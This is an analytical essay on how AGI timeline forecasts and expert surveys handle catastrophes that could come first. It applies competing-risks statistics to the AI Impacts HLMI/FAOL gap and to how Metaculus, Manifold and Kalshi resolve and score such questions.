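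Suppose AGI will arrive in 40 years if there is no war, and there is an even chance of a war before then. If the war would delay AGI by 10 years, the average arrival time is 45 years, and if it would delay AGI by 30 years, the average is 55. But if a war that causes a 40-year delay counts as a catastrophe, the condition excludes it and the average drops back to 40. Judging by the forecasts alone, a terrible war would seem better for AI progress than a moderately bad one. The commenter acknowledged that real setbacks vary in size, so in practice the estimate would follow a more complicated curve that eventually turns downward.

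Resampling doesn't solve this problem, because the jump comes from having a threshold. Any forecast that removes events above some level of severity and keeps the rest will have this jump, including a catastrophe-removed forecast. In the surveys, the word "major" sets the threshold but is undefined, so two respondents who agree on the chance and effects of a recession could still give different dates. An all-things-considered forecast has no threshold, so making a setback worse can only delay AGI or make it less likely.

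### When war and AGI share causes

Resampling recovers the 50 years because Alice's two dates are independent, but real ones probably aren't. One commenter questioned this independence by pointing to ENIAC, an early computer used for artillery tables and nuclear weapons simulations. Military conflict can increase both the risk of nuclear war and investment in computing. Another commenter thought shared causes like this made it unclear what the resampled forecast was supposed to measure.

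Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to live in a calm world or in an arms race. In the calm world, AGI has a hazard of 1% a year and there is no risk of war. In the arms race, AGI and war each have a hazard of 5% a year. If war were impossible but the arms race could still happen, her median AGI date would be 28 years away.

Resampling gives 40 years because it tends to replace futures where AGI arrives early with futures where it arrives late. For example, a war in year 10 can happen only in an arms race, where AGI was probably also fairly close. Resampling replaces that future with one that has gone ten years without war or AGI, and there is a 71% chance that such a future is in the calm world, where AGI is slow to arrive.

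It isn't obvious that 28 years is right either, because the absence of war might mean that the arms race never started. The AGI hazard would then be 1% a year, and the median would be 69 years away. "Leave out nuclear war" could therefore mean 28, 40 or 69 years, depending on what else would have to change for there to be no war. The second commenter thought it simpler to ask Alice what she would predict about AGI if the other considerations were removed from her model. That is better than asking for a conditional probability, but she would still have to decide whether the arms race is one of those considerations.

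### Competing risks in medicine

Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for much longer. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria*, a study of people with diabetes, traces it back to the 1760s, when d'Alembert and Bernoulli studied how inoculation affected deaths from smallpox. People who die of smallpox can't die of anything else later, so the death counts for other diseases can understate how deadly those diseases would have been without smallpox.

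*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a *competing event* as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, someone who has died of heart disease cannot then die of prostate cancer. The *crude risk* is the probability of dying of prostate cancer by a certain date with other causes of death still operating, and it corresponds to an all-things-considered forecast. The *net risk* is what that probability would be if the other causes were eliminated, and it corresponds to a catastrophe-removed forecast. The paper's list of standard quantities has no equivalent of the no-catastrophe-first forecast. The equivalent would be the timing of prostate cancer deaths among only those patients who eventually die of prostate cancer, and it is hard to see why a doctor would want that.

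Crude risks can mislead too. Young and colleagues use data from a trial of oestrogen therapy in which 26 of the 125 patients on a high dose died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of the 127 on a placebo. But 63 patients on the high dose died of other causes, compared with 54 on the placebo. Some of the apparent protection might have come from patients dying of something else first. An all-things-considered AGI forecast is ambiguous in the same way, because it falls both when AI progress looks harder and when war looks more likely.

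Resampling closely resembles the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard way to estimate how long patients or machines last when some leave the study early. *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (Tichy, 2025) describes an interpretation that Efron proposed in 1967. When a machine leaves the study still working, its share of the probability passes equally to the machines that remain. Suppose four machines start together. One fails after a year, one leaves the study after two years, and the others fail after three and four. Half of the departing machine's 25% passes to each of the two that remain, so the estimated chance of failure within a year stays at 25%. Dropping that machine from the data would raise the estimate to one in three and make the machines look less durable, just as dropping futures with a war makes AGI look closer.

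Efron's method requires that machines leave for reasons unrelated to when they would have failed. Doctors can rarely assume this about patients who die of something else. A weak heart, for example, may also make someone more likely to die of pneumonia.

### What the data can't tell

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that no amount of data can show whether two risks are independent if the data record only when each animal died and what killed it. For any such results, there is a model with independent risks that fits them exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence of independence. The same results are also consistent with many different net risks.

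Wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error. Tsiatis made up an example with two diseases, in which animals that would survive longer with one tend to die sooner from the other. According to his formulas, 37% of animals would live to age 10 if only the first disease existed. A researcher who assumed independence would calculate 14% if the link between the diseases was weak, and 0.2% if it was strong.

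The theorem also applies to forecasts, even though nobody can observe a thousand civilisations and record which got AGI before a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster publishes two curves, one for the chance that AGI comes first by each year and one for the chance that a catastrophe does. Those curves don't determine the forecaster's AGI forecast with catastrophe removed. In the arms-race example, Alice's median with war removed was 28 years. Another forecaster, who thinks AGI and war are independent, could publish the same two curves as Alice and have a median of 40 years with war removed.

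The curves do limit the catastrophe-removed probability. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* discusses bounds that Peterson worked out for a machine with two ways of failing. The bounds apply to AGI if removing war would leave the AGI date in each future unchanged. Futures in which AGI came first would still count, so the catastrophe-removed probability can't be lower than the all-things-considered one. It also can't be higher than the probability that either event has happened, because a future with neither by a given year would still have no AGI by then if war were removed. For Alice's original forecast, this puts the catastrophe-removed chance of AGI by year 50 between 37.5% and 75%, and the median between 29 and 100 years. Only the assumption of independence narrows these ranges to exactly 50% and 50 years.

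*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which the net risks can be worked out from data on individual characteristics. This is useful for patients, who vary in age and treatment, but AGI can be observed in only one world. A forecaster who wants to convert one type of forecast into another therefore has to argue on other grounds that the risks are independent or linked in a particular way.

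### Eliminating the catastrophe "somehow"

Recent work in statistics defines net risk as the result of an imaginary intervention. Young and colleagues describe it as the risk if everyone had received a given treatment and "we had somehow eliminated competing events". The word "somehow", which also appears in *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* and in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026), hides a real difficulty.

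Young and colleagues need three assumptions to estimate this risk from data. First, among patients who are alike on everything the researchers measured, knowing whether a patient had the competing event must not help predict that patient's risk of the event of interest. This rules out unmeasured shared causes, such as the arms race in Alice's case if nobody had recorded it. Second, some people in every such group must escape the competing event, so that there is someone to learn from. Third, the intervention must be well defined, which is doubtful when it consists of abolishing all other causes of death. This is just as doubtful for preventing nuclear war, because disarmament, a stable balance of power and a single world government would all prevent a war between states but would probably lead to very different amounts of AI research.

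Some statisticians avoid imagining a world without the competing event. *Causal treatment effect decompositions with time-to-event outcomes under competing events* (2026) discusses *separable effects*, an approach that divides a treatment into one part that affects only the event of interest and another that affects only the competing event. An arms race might be divided similarly into extra money for AI and extra hostility between states. A forecaster could then estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive with the extra money, no extra hostility, and the ordinary risk of war. This scenario is easier to picture than a world in which war is impossible, but the approach works only if governments could have the funding without the hostility.

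## Does the clause change what experts answer?

A survey could test the clause's effect by showing it to a random half of respondents and comparing the two sets of answers, but no survey of AI researchers seems to have done this. The AI Impacts surveys come closest to such a test. They randomly assigned respondents to questions about either HLMI, with the clause, or the full automation of labour (FAOL), without it, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI.

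Their answers were decades apart in all three surveys, as the table from Grace and colleagues shows.

| Survey | People asked (HLMI / FAOL) | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

It is also odd that experts expect FAOL later than HLMI. If an occupation is just a large and complicated task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

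Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes, one of which is that people who didn't see the clause expected a major disruption to science and allowed for it. In that case the clause could change the forecast by up to 69 years, and quoting the 2047 date without it would be a huge mistake. In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues still list the clause among the differences between the questions but no longer mention that respondents might have been expecting disruption.

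### Could expected derailments explain the gap?

Suppose, for illustration, that HLMI and FAOL are the same event and that only the clause separates the answers. The HLMI answers are then a catastrophe-removed forecast, with a median of 24 years, and the FAOL answers are an all-things-considered forecast, with a median of 93 years. Under the constant-hazard formulas given earlier, a 24-year median means an AGI hazard of 2.9% a year. Raising the median to 93 years would require the hazard of a permanent derailment to be about 2.9% a year too. Respondents would have to think civilisation is about as likely as not to permanently lose the ability to build advanced AI before building it.

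That is very pessimistic, and it is hard to reconcile with other answers in the survey. When AI Impacts asked 655 people to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, within 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14%. Other catastrophes would have to account for the rest.

The early part of the curve is a stronger test, because a constant risk of derailment hardly changes the 10% date, yet in the survey that date moved by a decade. The 20% dates in the table come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts. The other model figures are illustrative.

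| Years until the chance reaches | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, HLMI | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Survey, FAOL | 14 | 28 | 93 |
| Model, no derailment | 3.6 | 7.7 | 24 |
| Model, 2.9% derailment hazard | 3.9 | 8.8 | 93 |

A higher derailment hazard doesn't make the explanation work, because no constant hazard fits both the 10% and 50% dates. Moving the 10% date to year 14 would require a hazard of about 25% a year, and the curve would then level off just above 10% and never get near 50%.

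The raw answers are even harder to reconcile with permanent derailment. Among people who gave years, Adamczewski reports median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and 40, 70 and 100 years for FAOL. Someone who saw an even chance of permanent derailment could not name any year for the 90% point. They could have written "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. The mean answer for the 90% point of FAOL was about a million years, so no more than about 1% of people can have done that. (The survey had no "never" box to tick, which may have kept the number down.)

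Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If derailments alone caused that drop, and were equally likely however fast AI was advancing, the chance of one within 20 years would have to be at least 93%. These medians come from different people, so they don't describe anyone's actual beliefs, but 93% is so absurdly high that permanent derailment can't account for most of the gap.

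### What a temporary halt would have to look like

A temporary halt fits the 90% answers better, since it delays AI without preventing it. But it would have to start almost immediately, because by 2037, when the FAOL curve reaches 10%, the HLMI curve is already at roughly 33%. If halts were unrelated to the pace of AI research, at least 70% of the futures respondents had in mind would have to include a halt that began before 2037.

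The halt would also have to be extremely long. A single halt of fixed length, starting before anything else happened, would delay every point on the curve equally. In the pooled forecast, FAOL comes 10 years later than HLMI at the 10% point, 20 years later at the 20% point and 69 years later at the 50% point. A permanent slowdown matches this better. Each FAOL date is between 3.5 and 3.9 times as far away as the HLMI date, as if AI research had permanently dropped to little more than a quarter of its speed on the day of the survey. The median answers of people who gave years look more like one long halt, with delays of 35, 50 and 50 years. It would have to begin within about five years and last for around half a century.

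It is hard to think of an event that respondents could have expected with this much confidence. A former AI Impacts employee considers some candidates in *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay on the gap. Nuclear war and pandemics much worse than COVID are possible but not especially likely over the periods in question, and COVID did not set AI back by decades. Researchers might have expected campaigners to get AI development paused, but the campaign group PauseAI did not exist in 2016, when the gap first appeared. AI that falls short of HLMI might itself cause society to collapse. The former employee guesses that most people answering the FAOL question weren't thinking about disruption at all.

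Other answers in the 2023 survey support that guess. Sixty percent of respondents said progress in their own area of AI was faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17% said it was faster in the first half. The questions about narrower tasks had no clause either, but the pooled forecasts gave at least even odds that 33 of the 39 tasks would be feasible within ten years. They gave even odds that solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, would be feasible within 27 years. People who expected AI research to stall for half a century are unlikely to have given those dates, although some respondents may have seen the clause elsewhere in the survey.

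The gap was widest in 2022, at 104 years, when the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine were both recent, which does fit the disruption explanation. But only 202 people answered the FAOL question that year. Half of them gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so the 2164 date depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond their answers.

### Tasks, occupations and adoption

If disruption explains little of the gap, something else about the questions must explain most of it. The essay's best guess is that people have different things in mind when they read "task" and "occupation". They may think of a task as mental work, while an occupation such as surgery also requires physical work, in which case the gap partly reflects forecasts about robots. Or they may think of a task as narrow and well specified, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities that nobody has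 written down.

The questions also came with different examples. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. These questions could easily make full automation seem remote. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2016 survey, the median forecasts for AI researchers alone ranged from 80 years among people who had studied in Europe to 124 years among those who had studied in North America, while the pooled forecast for HLMI was 45 years. AI research is presumably one of the tasks that HLMI has to be able to do, so the gap appears with a single occupation, before respondents are asked about full automation. The clause could still explain the gap, because the question about AI researchers lacked it too.

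Walsh's 2017 survey offers some evidence about the examples. The experts judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades before forecasting when machines would be able to do most human professions. Their median dates of 2061 and 2065 are close to the 2061 that AI Impacts got for HLMI a year earlier, and more than 70 years before its FAOL date. Thinking about jobs first is evidently not enough to push a forecast into the next century. The evidence is weak, though, because Walsh asked about "most" professions, which let respondents ignore the hardest ones, while AI Impacts had just asked people to think of those.

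Finally, some respondents may have forecast when employers would actually replace everyone, even though both questions told them not to. The phrase "full automation of labour" does sound like an economic change. If this were the whole explanation, respondents would be predicting roughly 70 years in which machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people, but people still held some jobs. That's possible, but it seems unlikely that so many researchers had it in mind.

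These explanations can all be partly true, and the published results don't show how much each contributes. Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and merges them, which gives a median of 2073. If the clause made a large difference, that date would mix a forecast that excludes disruptions with one that includes them. But the clause probably explains little of the gap, so the more serious worry is that the merged forecast combines different ideas of what machines have to do.

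### Years or probabilities

The effect of question format, which has nothing to do with disruption, helps put the clause in perspective. In 2023, the pooled median for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who gave years and 34 among those who gave probabilities, though a perfectly consistent forecaster would give points on the same curve in either format.

The pattern has appeared in every AI Impacts survey and for every kind of milestone. For retail salespeople, Adamczewski found that the median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance of automation by then. Among respondents asked instead for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Psychologists had documented similar effects before the first survey, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally.

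So a change that should make no difference doubled the median. In the illustrative model used above, removing a derailment hazard of 1% a year should bring the median forward from about 29 years to 24. Even if experts apply the clause exactly as intended, it could therefore affect their answers less than the layout of the question does. For the same reason, comparing separate surveys can't isolate the clause's effect. The 2019 survey described earlier also changed other wording, and AI Impacts warns that much of its data is not directly comparable as a result.

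### What respondents do with the clause

Respondents could take the clause as a literal condition, ignore it, or leave catastrophes out of their forecast. Garrabrant and one commenter thought most people leave catastrophes out, though the commenter added "provided they think about it at all", which allows for people who ignore the clause. If people never think of war when they forecast AI, they would give the same date with or without the clause.

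This account is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of a few people who think a lot about forecasting. Machine-learning researchers filling in a 15-minute survey may respond differently.

The hazard test above assumed that respondents left catastrophes out. If they instead read the clause literally, as a statistician would, disruption explains the gap more easily, because the HLMI date becomes earlier while the FAOL date stays late. When the illustration is rerun on that basis, a derailment hazard of only 1.3% a year produces medians of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But permanent derailment still doesn't reproduce the survey's other results. The 10% date moves from 3.6 to 7.1 years, well short of 14, and the all-things-considered curve levels off at 54%, which doesn't explain why many people gave a year for a 90% chance of FAOL.

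A 2026 expert survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely its condition was to be met. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Taking 2050 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely if the condition is met, the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, though medians from two questions don't combine exactly. The remaining 20% covers technical failure and disagreement among the panel as well as catastrophe. Readers can see how much probability this condition removes, which they can't do for the AI Impacts clause. The highlights don't show whether the experts considered only futures with AGI when they chose a year.

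### A test that would settle it

AI Impacts could test the effect of the clause by showing it to only some respondents. It ran a similar comparison in 2023, when it gave some respondents an old version of a question about the priority of AI safety research and others a version with one extra example. The answers didn't differ significantly, so the team pooled them.

The simplest test of the clause uses four groups of experts. Two groups get the HLMI question and two get the FAOL question, with the clause included for one group in each pair. Everything else, including the preceding questions, stays the same. If the clause causes the gap, adding it to FAOL should make the forecast decades earlier, and removing it from HLMI should make the forecast later. If the dates barely change, the gap comes from asking about tasks in one question and occupations in the other. Half of each group should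 give years and half probabilities, to separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the clause. A "never" option would help distinguish permanent derailments from delays.

This would measure the size of the effect but not how people interpret the words. To learn that, researchers could tell one further group to imagine that catastrophes can't happen, another to consider only futures in which HLMI comes before any catastrophe, and a third to take everything into account. Alice, in the earlier example, would answer 50, 29 and 100 years respectively. Comparing these groups with the one that saw the usual clause would show which instruction the clause most resembles. If one group's instructions include vivid examples, the others' should too, because examples can themselves change answers. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, people gave estimates of extinction risk from AI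 that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts points out that this result has been seen only once, but it is a good reason to be careful.

The essay on the gap suggests asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL. This would show whether individuals hold such different views of the two, although many would notice the similarity and adjust their second answer to match. Analyzing the first answers separately would mostly solve that problem.

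The experiment would need a fairly large sample. In the illustrative model, if respondents assume a derailment hazard of 1% a year, the clause should raise the average probability of HLMI within 40 years by about 10 percentage points. Individual answers to that question vary widely, with the middle 70% running from 10% to 95%, so each group would need roughly 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, the difference is only 5 points, and each group would need about 900 people. Around 850 people gave probabilities for HLMI in 2023. Splitting them into two groups would probably have revealed a 10-point difference, but could easily have missed a 5-point one.

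## What happens to an AGI question if a catastrophe comes first?

Expert surveys state their assumptions in advance, but a forecasting platform has to decide afterwards which forecasts to score. If a catastrophe prevents AGI, the platform can lower the scores of everyone who expected AGI or cancel the question. Forecasters who care about their scores should give different answers depending on which they expect the platform to do.

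Metaculus' main AGI question has no clause about catastrophes. Read literally, it would resolve the same way if a war permanently ended AI research as it would if AGI turned out to be impossible. But the site's general rules give Metaculus some discretion to cancel the question instead. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the question would be neither resolved nor cancelled.

### Ambiguous, annulled or later than the range

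Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer, and it scores nobody in either case. Its administrators resolve a question as *Ambiguous* when they can't establish the facts, for example because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. They resolve it as *Annulled* when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, often because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Until April 2023 Metaculus used "Ambiguous" for both, so if an older question is set to resolve as ambiguous if some event occurs, that often means annulment in today's terms.

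If a war destroyed a laboratory rumoured to have a working AGI, administrators might never find out whether the system had passed the tests, and "Ambiguous" would be the right resolution. If the war had clearly stopped the research before anyone built AGI, administrators could cancel the question only by arguing that it had assumed no such war would happen.

The case for annulling an AGI date question after a catastrophe looks weak if the question has an *open upper bound*. The argument for annulment is that many of the assumptions in Metaculus questions are unstated, as Metaculus acknowledges. It advises question writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails, but they can't anticipate everything. However, Metaculus' policy is to follow the written criteria whenever possible, and an open upper bound lets forecasters put some of their probability after the last date on the scale.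 If the event hasn't happened by then, the question can resolve as later than that date. For instance, when Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, the booster had not launched by the last date on the scale, so the question resolved as later than 29 March 2022.

### The main AGI question

Besides the adversarial Turing test, Metaculus requires a single system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, answer exam-style questions in many subjects with 90% average accuracy, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. The criteria set no conditions on the state of the world and don't mention war, extinction, economic collapse or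 a ban on AI.

The probability beyond the upper bound therefore includes the chance that AGI is impossible, that it takes more than 170 years, or that government bans or a catastrophe permanently prevent it. In early 2025, forecasters gave these possibilities a combined probability of 1.7%. A catastrophe that only delayed AGI would be counted as a later date within the range.

That share depends on where the scale ends. If Metaculus moved the upper bound from 2199 to 2080, the share would grow to include the probability forecasters had given to the years in between, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI or catastrophes. The median would stay at April 2030. Readers therefore can't use the share as a measure of pessimism without knowing the upper bound.

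### Why cancelling the question raises the forecast

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by some deadline, a 20% chance that a catastrophe comes first, and a 20% chance of neither. The forecaster enters a probability *q* on a yes-or-no question about AGI by the deadline. If the question resolves No after a catastrophe, the expected penalty is

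0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*²

The derivative is −1.2(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*, which is zero at *q* = 0.6. The best forecast is 60%.

If a catastrophe annuls the question, the 20% of futures with a catastrophe no longer contribute anything, and the expected penalty is

0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*²

The derivative is now −1.2(1 − *q*) + 0.4*q*, which is zero at *q* = 0.75. The best forecast is 75%, the probability of AGI given that no catastrophe comes first (60 divided by 80).

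| Forecast | Expected penalty if catastrophe resolves No | Expected penalty if catastrophe annuls |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.168 |
| 75% | 0.263 | 0.150 |

Annulment has this effect under any proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. The forecaster has an 80% chance of being scored, on a question that then has a 75% chance of resolving Yes. Annulment therefore multiplies the expected score of every possible answer by 0.8, which leaves 75% as the best answer. Metaculus relies on this effect in its conditional pairs, where it annuls the question whose condition isn't met.

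A forecaster who enters 75% is correctly answering the question that the platform will score. But a reader who takes the 75% as the chance of AGI by the deadline will overestimate that chance by 15 points.

The best forecast rises as a platform annuls more of the outcomes in which AGI doesn't arrive. If it annulled all of them, forecasts would be scored only when AGI arrived, and the best forecast would be 100%. Metaculus warns question writers about questions that can realistically only resolve as Yes or Annulled, because they are biased and create bad incentives. A clause that annuls the question if a catastrophe comes first creates a milder version of this problem, which gets worse as the catastrophe becomes more likely.

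The format of the question also matters. Alice, in the earlier example, thought that AGI and a nuclear war were each equally likely to come at any time in the next century. If a platform asked her for the date of AGI and annulled the question if war came first, her best forecast would be the no-catastrophe-first one, with a median of 29 years. But suppose it asked a separate yes-or-no question for each year, and annulled each one only if war came before both AGI and that question's deadline. Her forecasts would then reach 50% at about year 42, when there is a one-third chance that AGI has come first, a one-third chance that war has, and a one-third chance that neither has happened. The results differ because the two formats treat some futures differently. If war broke out in year 60, before AGI, the date question would be annulled, but the yes-or-no question for year 42 would already have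 resolved as No.

### Questions with an explicit condition

Metaculus has also asked when an AI catastrophe will happen, if there is one this century. It defines the catastrophe as the deployment of AI systems killing at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and the question resolves as ambiguous if no such catastrophe happens before 2100. This is the reverse of a "no major disruption" condition, because the forecast covers only futures with a catastrophe.

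The conditional question's dates don't show how likely forecasters think the catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both give a median of 2045. The word "if" in the title makes this fairly obvious. An AGI question with an annulment rule in its small print has the same kind of condition, but a reader who sees only the title and the median would miss it.

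The condition is also prominent in Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, a play-money market that resolves N/A, cancelling the trades, if humanity is extinct. Traders put 42% on an "AI winter", 30% on benign superintelligence, 15% on an international moratorium and 13% on other reasons. These add up to 100% because extinction isn't one of the options. If the chance of survival were 80%, the overall chance of surviving with a benign superintelligence would be 24% (80% of 30%).

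The rules on extinction are clear, but the market could resolve in several ways after a lesser catastrophe. If nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation halts AI progress and people survive, that counts under "Other". But if the collapse makes the question impossible to resolve, the market resolves N/A or Manifold's staff decide the outcome. A trader betting on collapse therefore can't tell whether a correct prediction would pay out.

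The other options are odd as well, and a precise condition is not much use when the outcomes don't mean what their names suggest. The market's creator has clarified that any superintelligence counts as "benign" if humanity survives as a species, even if it kills many people. If there is no superintelligence and no significant political restraint, the market resolves to "AI winter", even if superintelligence still looks like a realistic possibility.

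### What the exchanges would do

Kalshi, an exchange where Americans can bet real money on future events, has contracts on AGI announcements. According to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page in the Solflare cryptocurrency wallet app that displays one of them, the contract pays out if any company officially and explicitly announces before the deadline that it has achieved AGI. Claims of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" systems don't count. In June 2026 the prices implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031.

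Another contract concerns only OpenAI. In April 2026, the price in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* implied a 44% chance that it would do so before 2030. The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the US regulator of such exchanges, lists a Kalshi contract under the more accurate title "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?"

Neither contract's rules include a catastrophe clause. If a war cut off the chip supply and no company announced AGI by the deadline, the contract should resolve No. The price is therefore closer to an unconditional forecast than to one that assumes no catastrophe, although it is a forecast of an announcement rather than of AGI itself. The curve also flattens quickly, rising only nine points in the two years after the start of 2029. It seems more likely that traders expect a company that hasn't announced AGI by then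 to have some reason not to, though they might instead be worried about derailments.

Kalshi's general rules could still override this in a crisis. Under Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), the exchange decides how to divide the money fairly between the two sides if missing data or another contingency makes it impossible to determine an outcome. It can also postpone the expiry date until data becomes available. The rulebook's definition of an emergency includes wars and natural disasters that severely affect the exchange. But these rules mostly deal with outcomes that are hard to determine, and a war can stop AI research without making it hard to tell whether anyone has announced AGI. The contract on any company accepts reports from about twenty news organisations, so it could still be resolved without much trouble if a few of them closed.

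A case from 2026 shows how much depends on the exact wording of a question's resolution rules. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes bets on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. When reports emerged on 28 February that he had been killed, many traders on Kalshi expected the contract to resolve Yes. Kalshi instead settled it at the last price before his death, because its rules made an exception for death. PredictIt, a smaller platform, resolved a similar question as Yes. On Polymarket's international platform, death counted as leaving office, but traders argued over whether there had been a "consensus of credible reporting" before the deadline that day.

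Kalshi's exception applies only when a person is the main subject of a contract, so it doesn't cover AGI. If an exchange did settle an AGI contract at the last price after a catastrophe, the effect would be much like annulment. For the forecaster with the 60%, 20% and 20% chances, a contract that pays $1 for Yes is worth 0.6 + 0.2*p* if the price stays at *p* until the contract settles. Setting this equal to *p* gives a price of 75 cents. Refunding the purchase price also gives 75 cents.

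### When nobody is left to keep score

Even if a question states that it resolves No in the event of human extinction, forecasters have no incentive to take extinction into account, because nobody would be left to score them. The same is true of any disaster that would shut down the platform or make its users stop caring about their scores.

In the example, suppose the 20% risk of catastrophe is split evenly between catastrophes that would wipe out the platform and ones that would leave it running. If the question resolves No after a catastrophe, the forecaster can expect to be scored in 90% of futures, and AGI arrives in two thirds of those.

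| Rule for catastrophes | Platform always survives | Platform survives half the time | Platform never survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves No | 60% | 66.7% | 75% |
| Annuls the question | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Forecasters enter the forecasts that give them the best expected score. A clause that resolves catastrophes as No therefore helps only with catastrophes that people and the platform survive. These still include most of the derailments that planners worry about in the next decade. Metaculus would still operate after a blockade of Taiwan, a deep recession or an international ban on large training runs. If a ban delayed AGI by ten years, forecasters who had ignored that possibility would score worse when the question resolved.

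"Eventually" could mean the end of 2199, though. If AGI never arrives, no one can be scored on the main Metaculus question until then, unless administrators decide earlier that its criteria have conclusively failed. Today's forecasters will be dead by then even without a catastrophe. If they cared only about points earned while alive, they would put all their probability on the next several decades. The 1.7% probability on dates after 2199 therefore suggests that some forecasters are simply trying to be accurate. A Metaculus question on whether humans will go extinct by 2100 suggests the same. No one can ever be rewarded for predicting Yes, yet the community prediction was 1% at one point, after 682 forecasts.

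Incentives may still have an effect. In an informal poll at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, where nobody was competing for points, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 19%. But people who attend such a conference are likely to be unusually worried, so the scoring system can't explain all of the difference.

One way around the problem is to score forecasts before the questions resolve. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 80 superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophes and AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-run questions. This rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer, so they can be scored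 within months, whether or not a catastrophe happens later. The drawback is that if the other forecasters ignore catastrophes, the best strategy is to ignore them too.

### Are the forecasts consistent?

About 100 forecasts on Elicit, a website that once collected predictions, averaged roughly 12% for an existential catastrophe before AGI. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question gave a probability of only 1.7% to dates after 2199. That figure should be at least as high as the Elicit average if every such catastrophe prevented AGI for good.

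The forecasts may come from different people, and the survival effect pushes the Metaculus figure down, but the most important explanation may be that AGI had come to look much closer, which left less time for a catastrophe to happen first. Hadshar reports that Metaculus' median for AGI was 2040 in October 2022, about 18 years away. If the people on Elicit had similar expectations, the constant-hazard formula implies that they saw a catastrophe risk of about 0.5% a year. By early 2025 the median was only about five years away. With the same annual risk, the chance of a catastrophe before AGI falls from 12% to a little under 4%. This calculation is only illustrative, and the true figure would be somewhat higher because the Metaculus curve has a longer tail than the formula assumes. But in this calculation the shorter timeline accounts for most of the gap, without assuming that anyone was irrational.

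The two numbers are also calculated differently. The Elicit figure is an average, while Metaculus bases its community prediction on the median of recent forecasts. A small group of very worried people can account for most of an average but barely affect a median. For example, if 85 people think the risk is 2% and 15 think it is 70%, the average is about 12% but the median is 2%.

The events don't quite match either. An existential catastrophe usually means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which includes an unshakeable global dictatorship. Such a regime might well build AGI, and the Metaculus question would then resolve with an ordinary date. People answering on Elicit may also have had a more demanding idea of AGI in mind. If so, a catastrophe caused by a system that had already passed Metaculus' tests would come "before AGI" on Elicit but after it on Metaculus.

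The Metaculus interface makes it easy to forget about catastrophes. Forecasters draw their curve by adjusting one or more humps of probability. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 but sees a 12% chance that it never arrives can't express this well with one hump. They have to add a second, push it past the end of the scale, and give it the right weight. Many people probably draw only the first. The Elicit question asked about catastrophe directly, so forecasters had to think about the risk to answer it.

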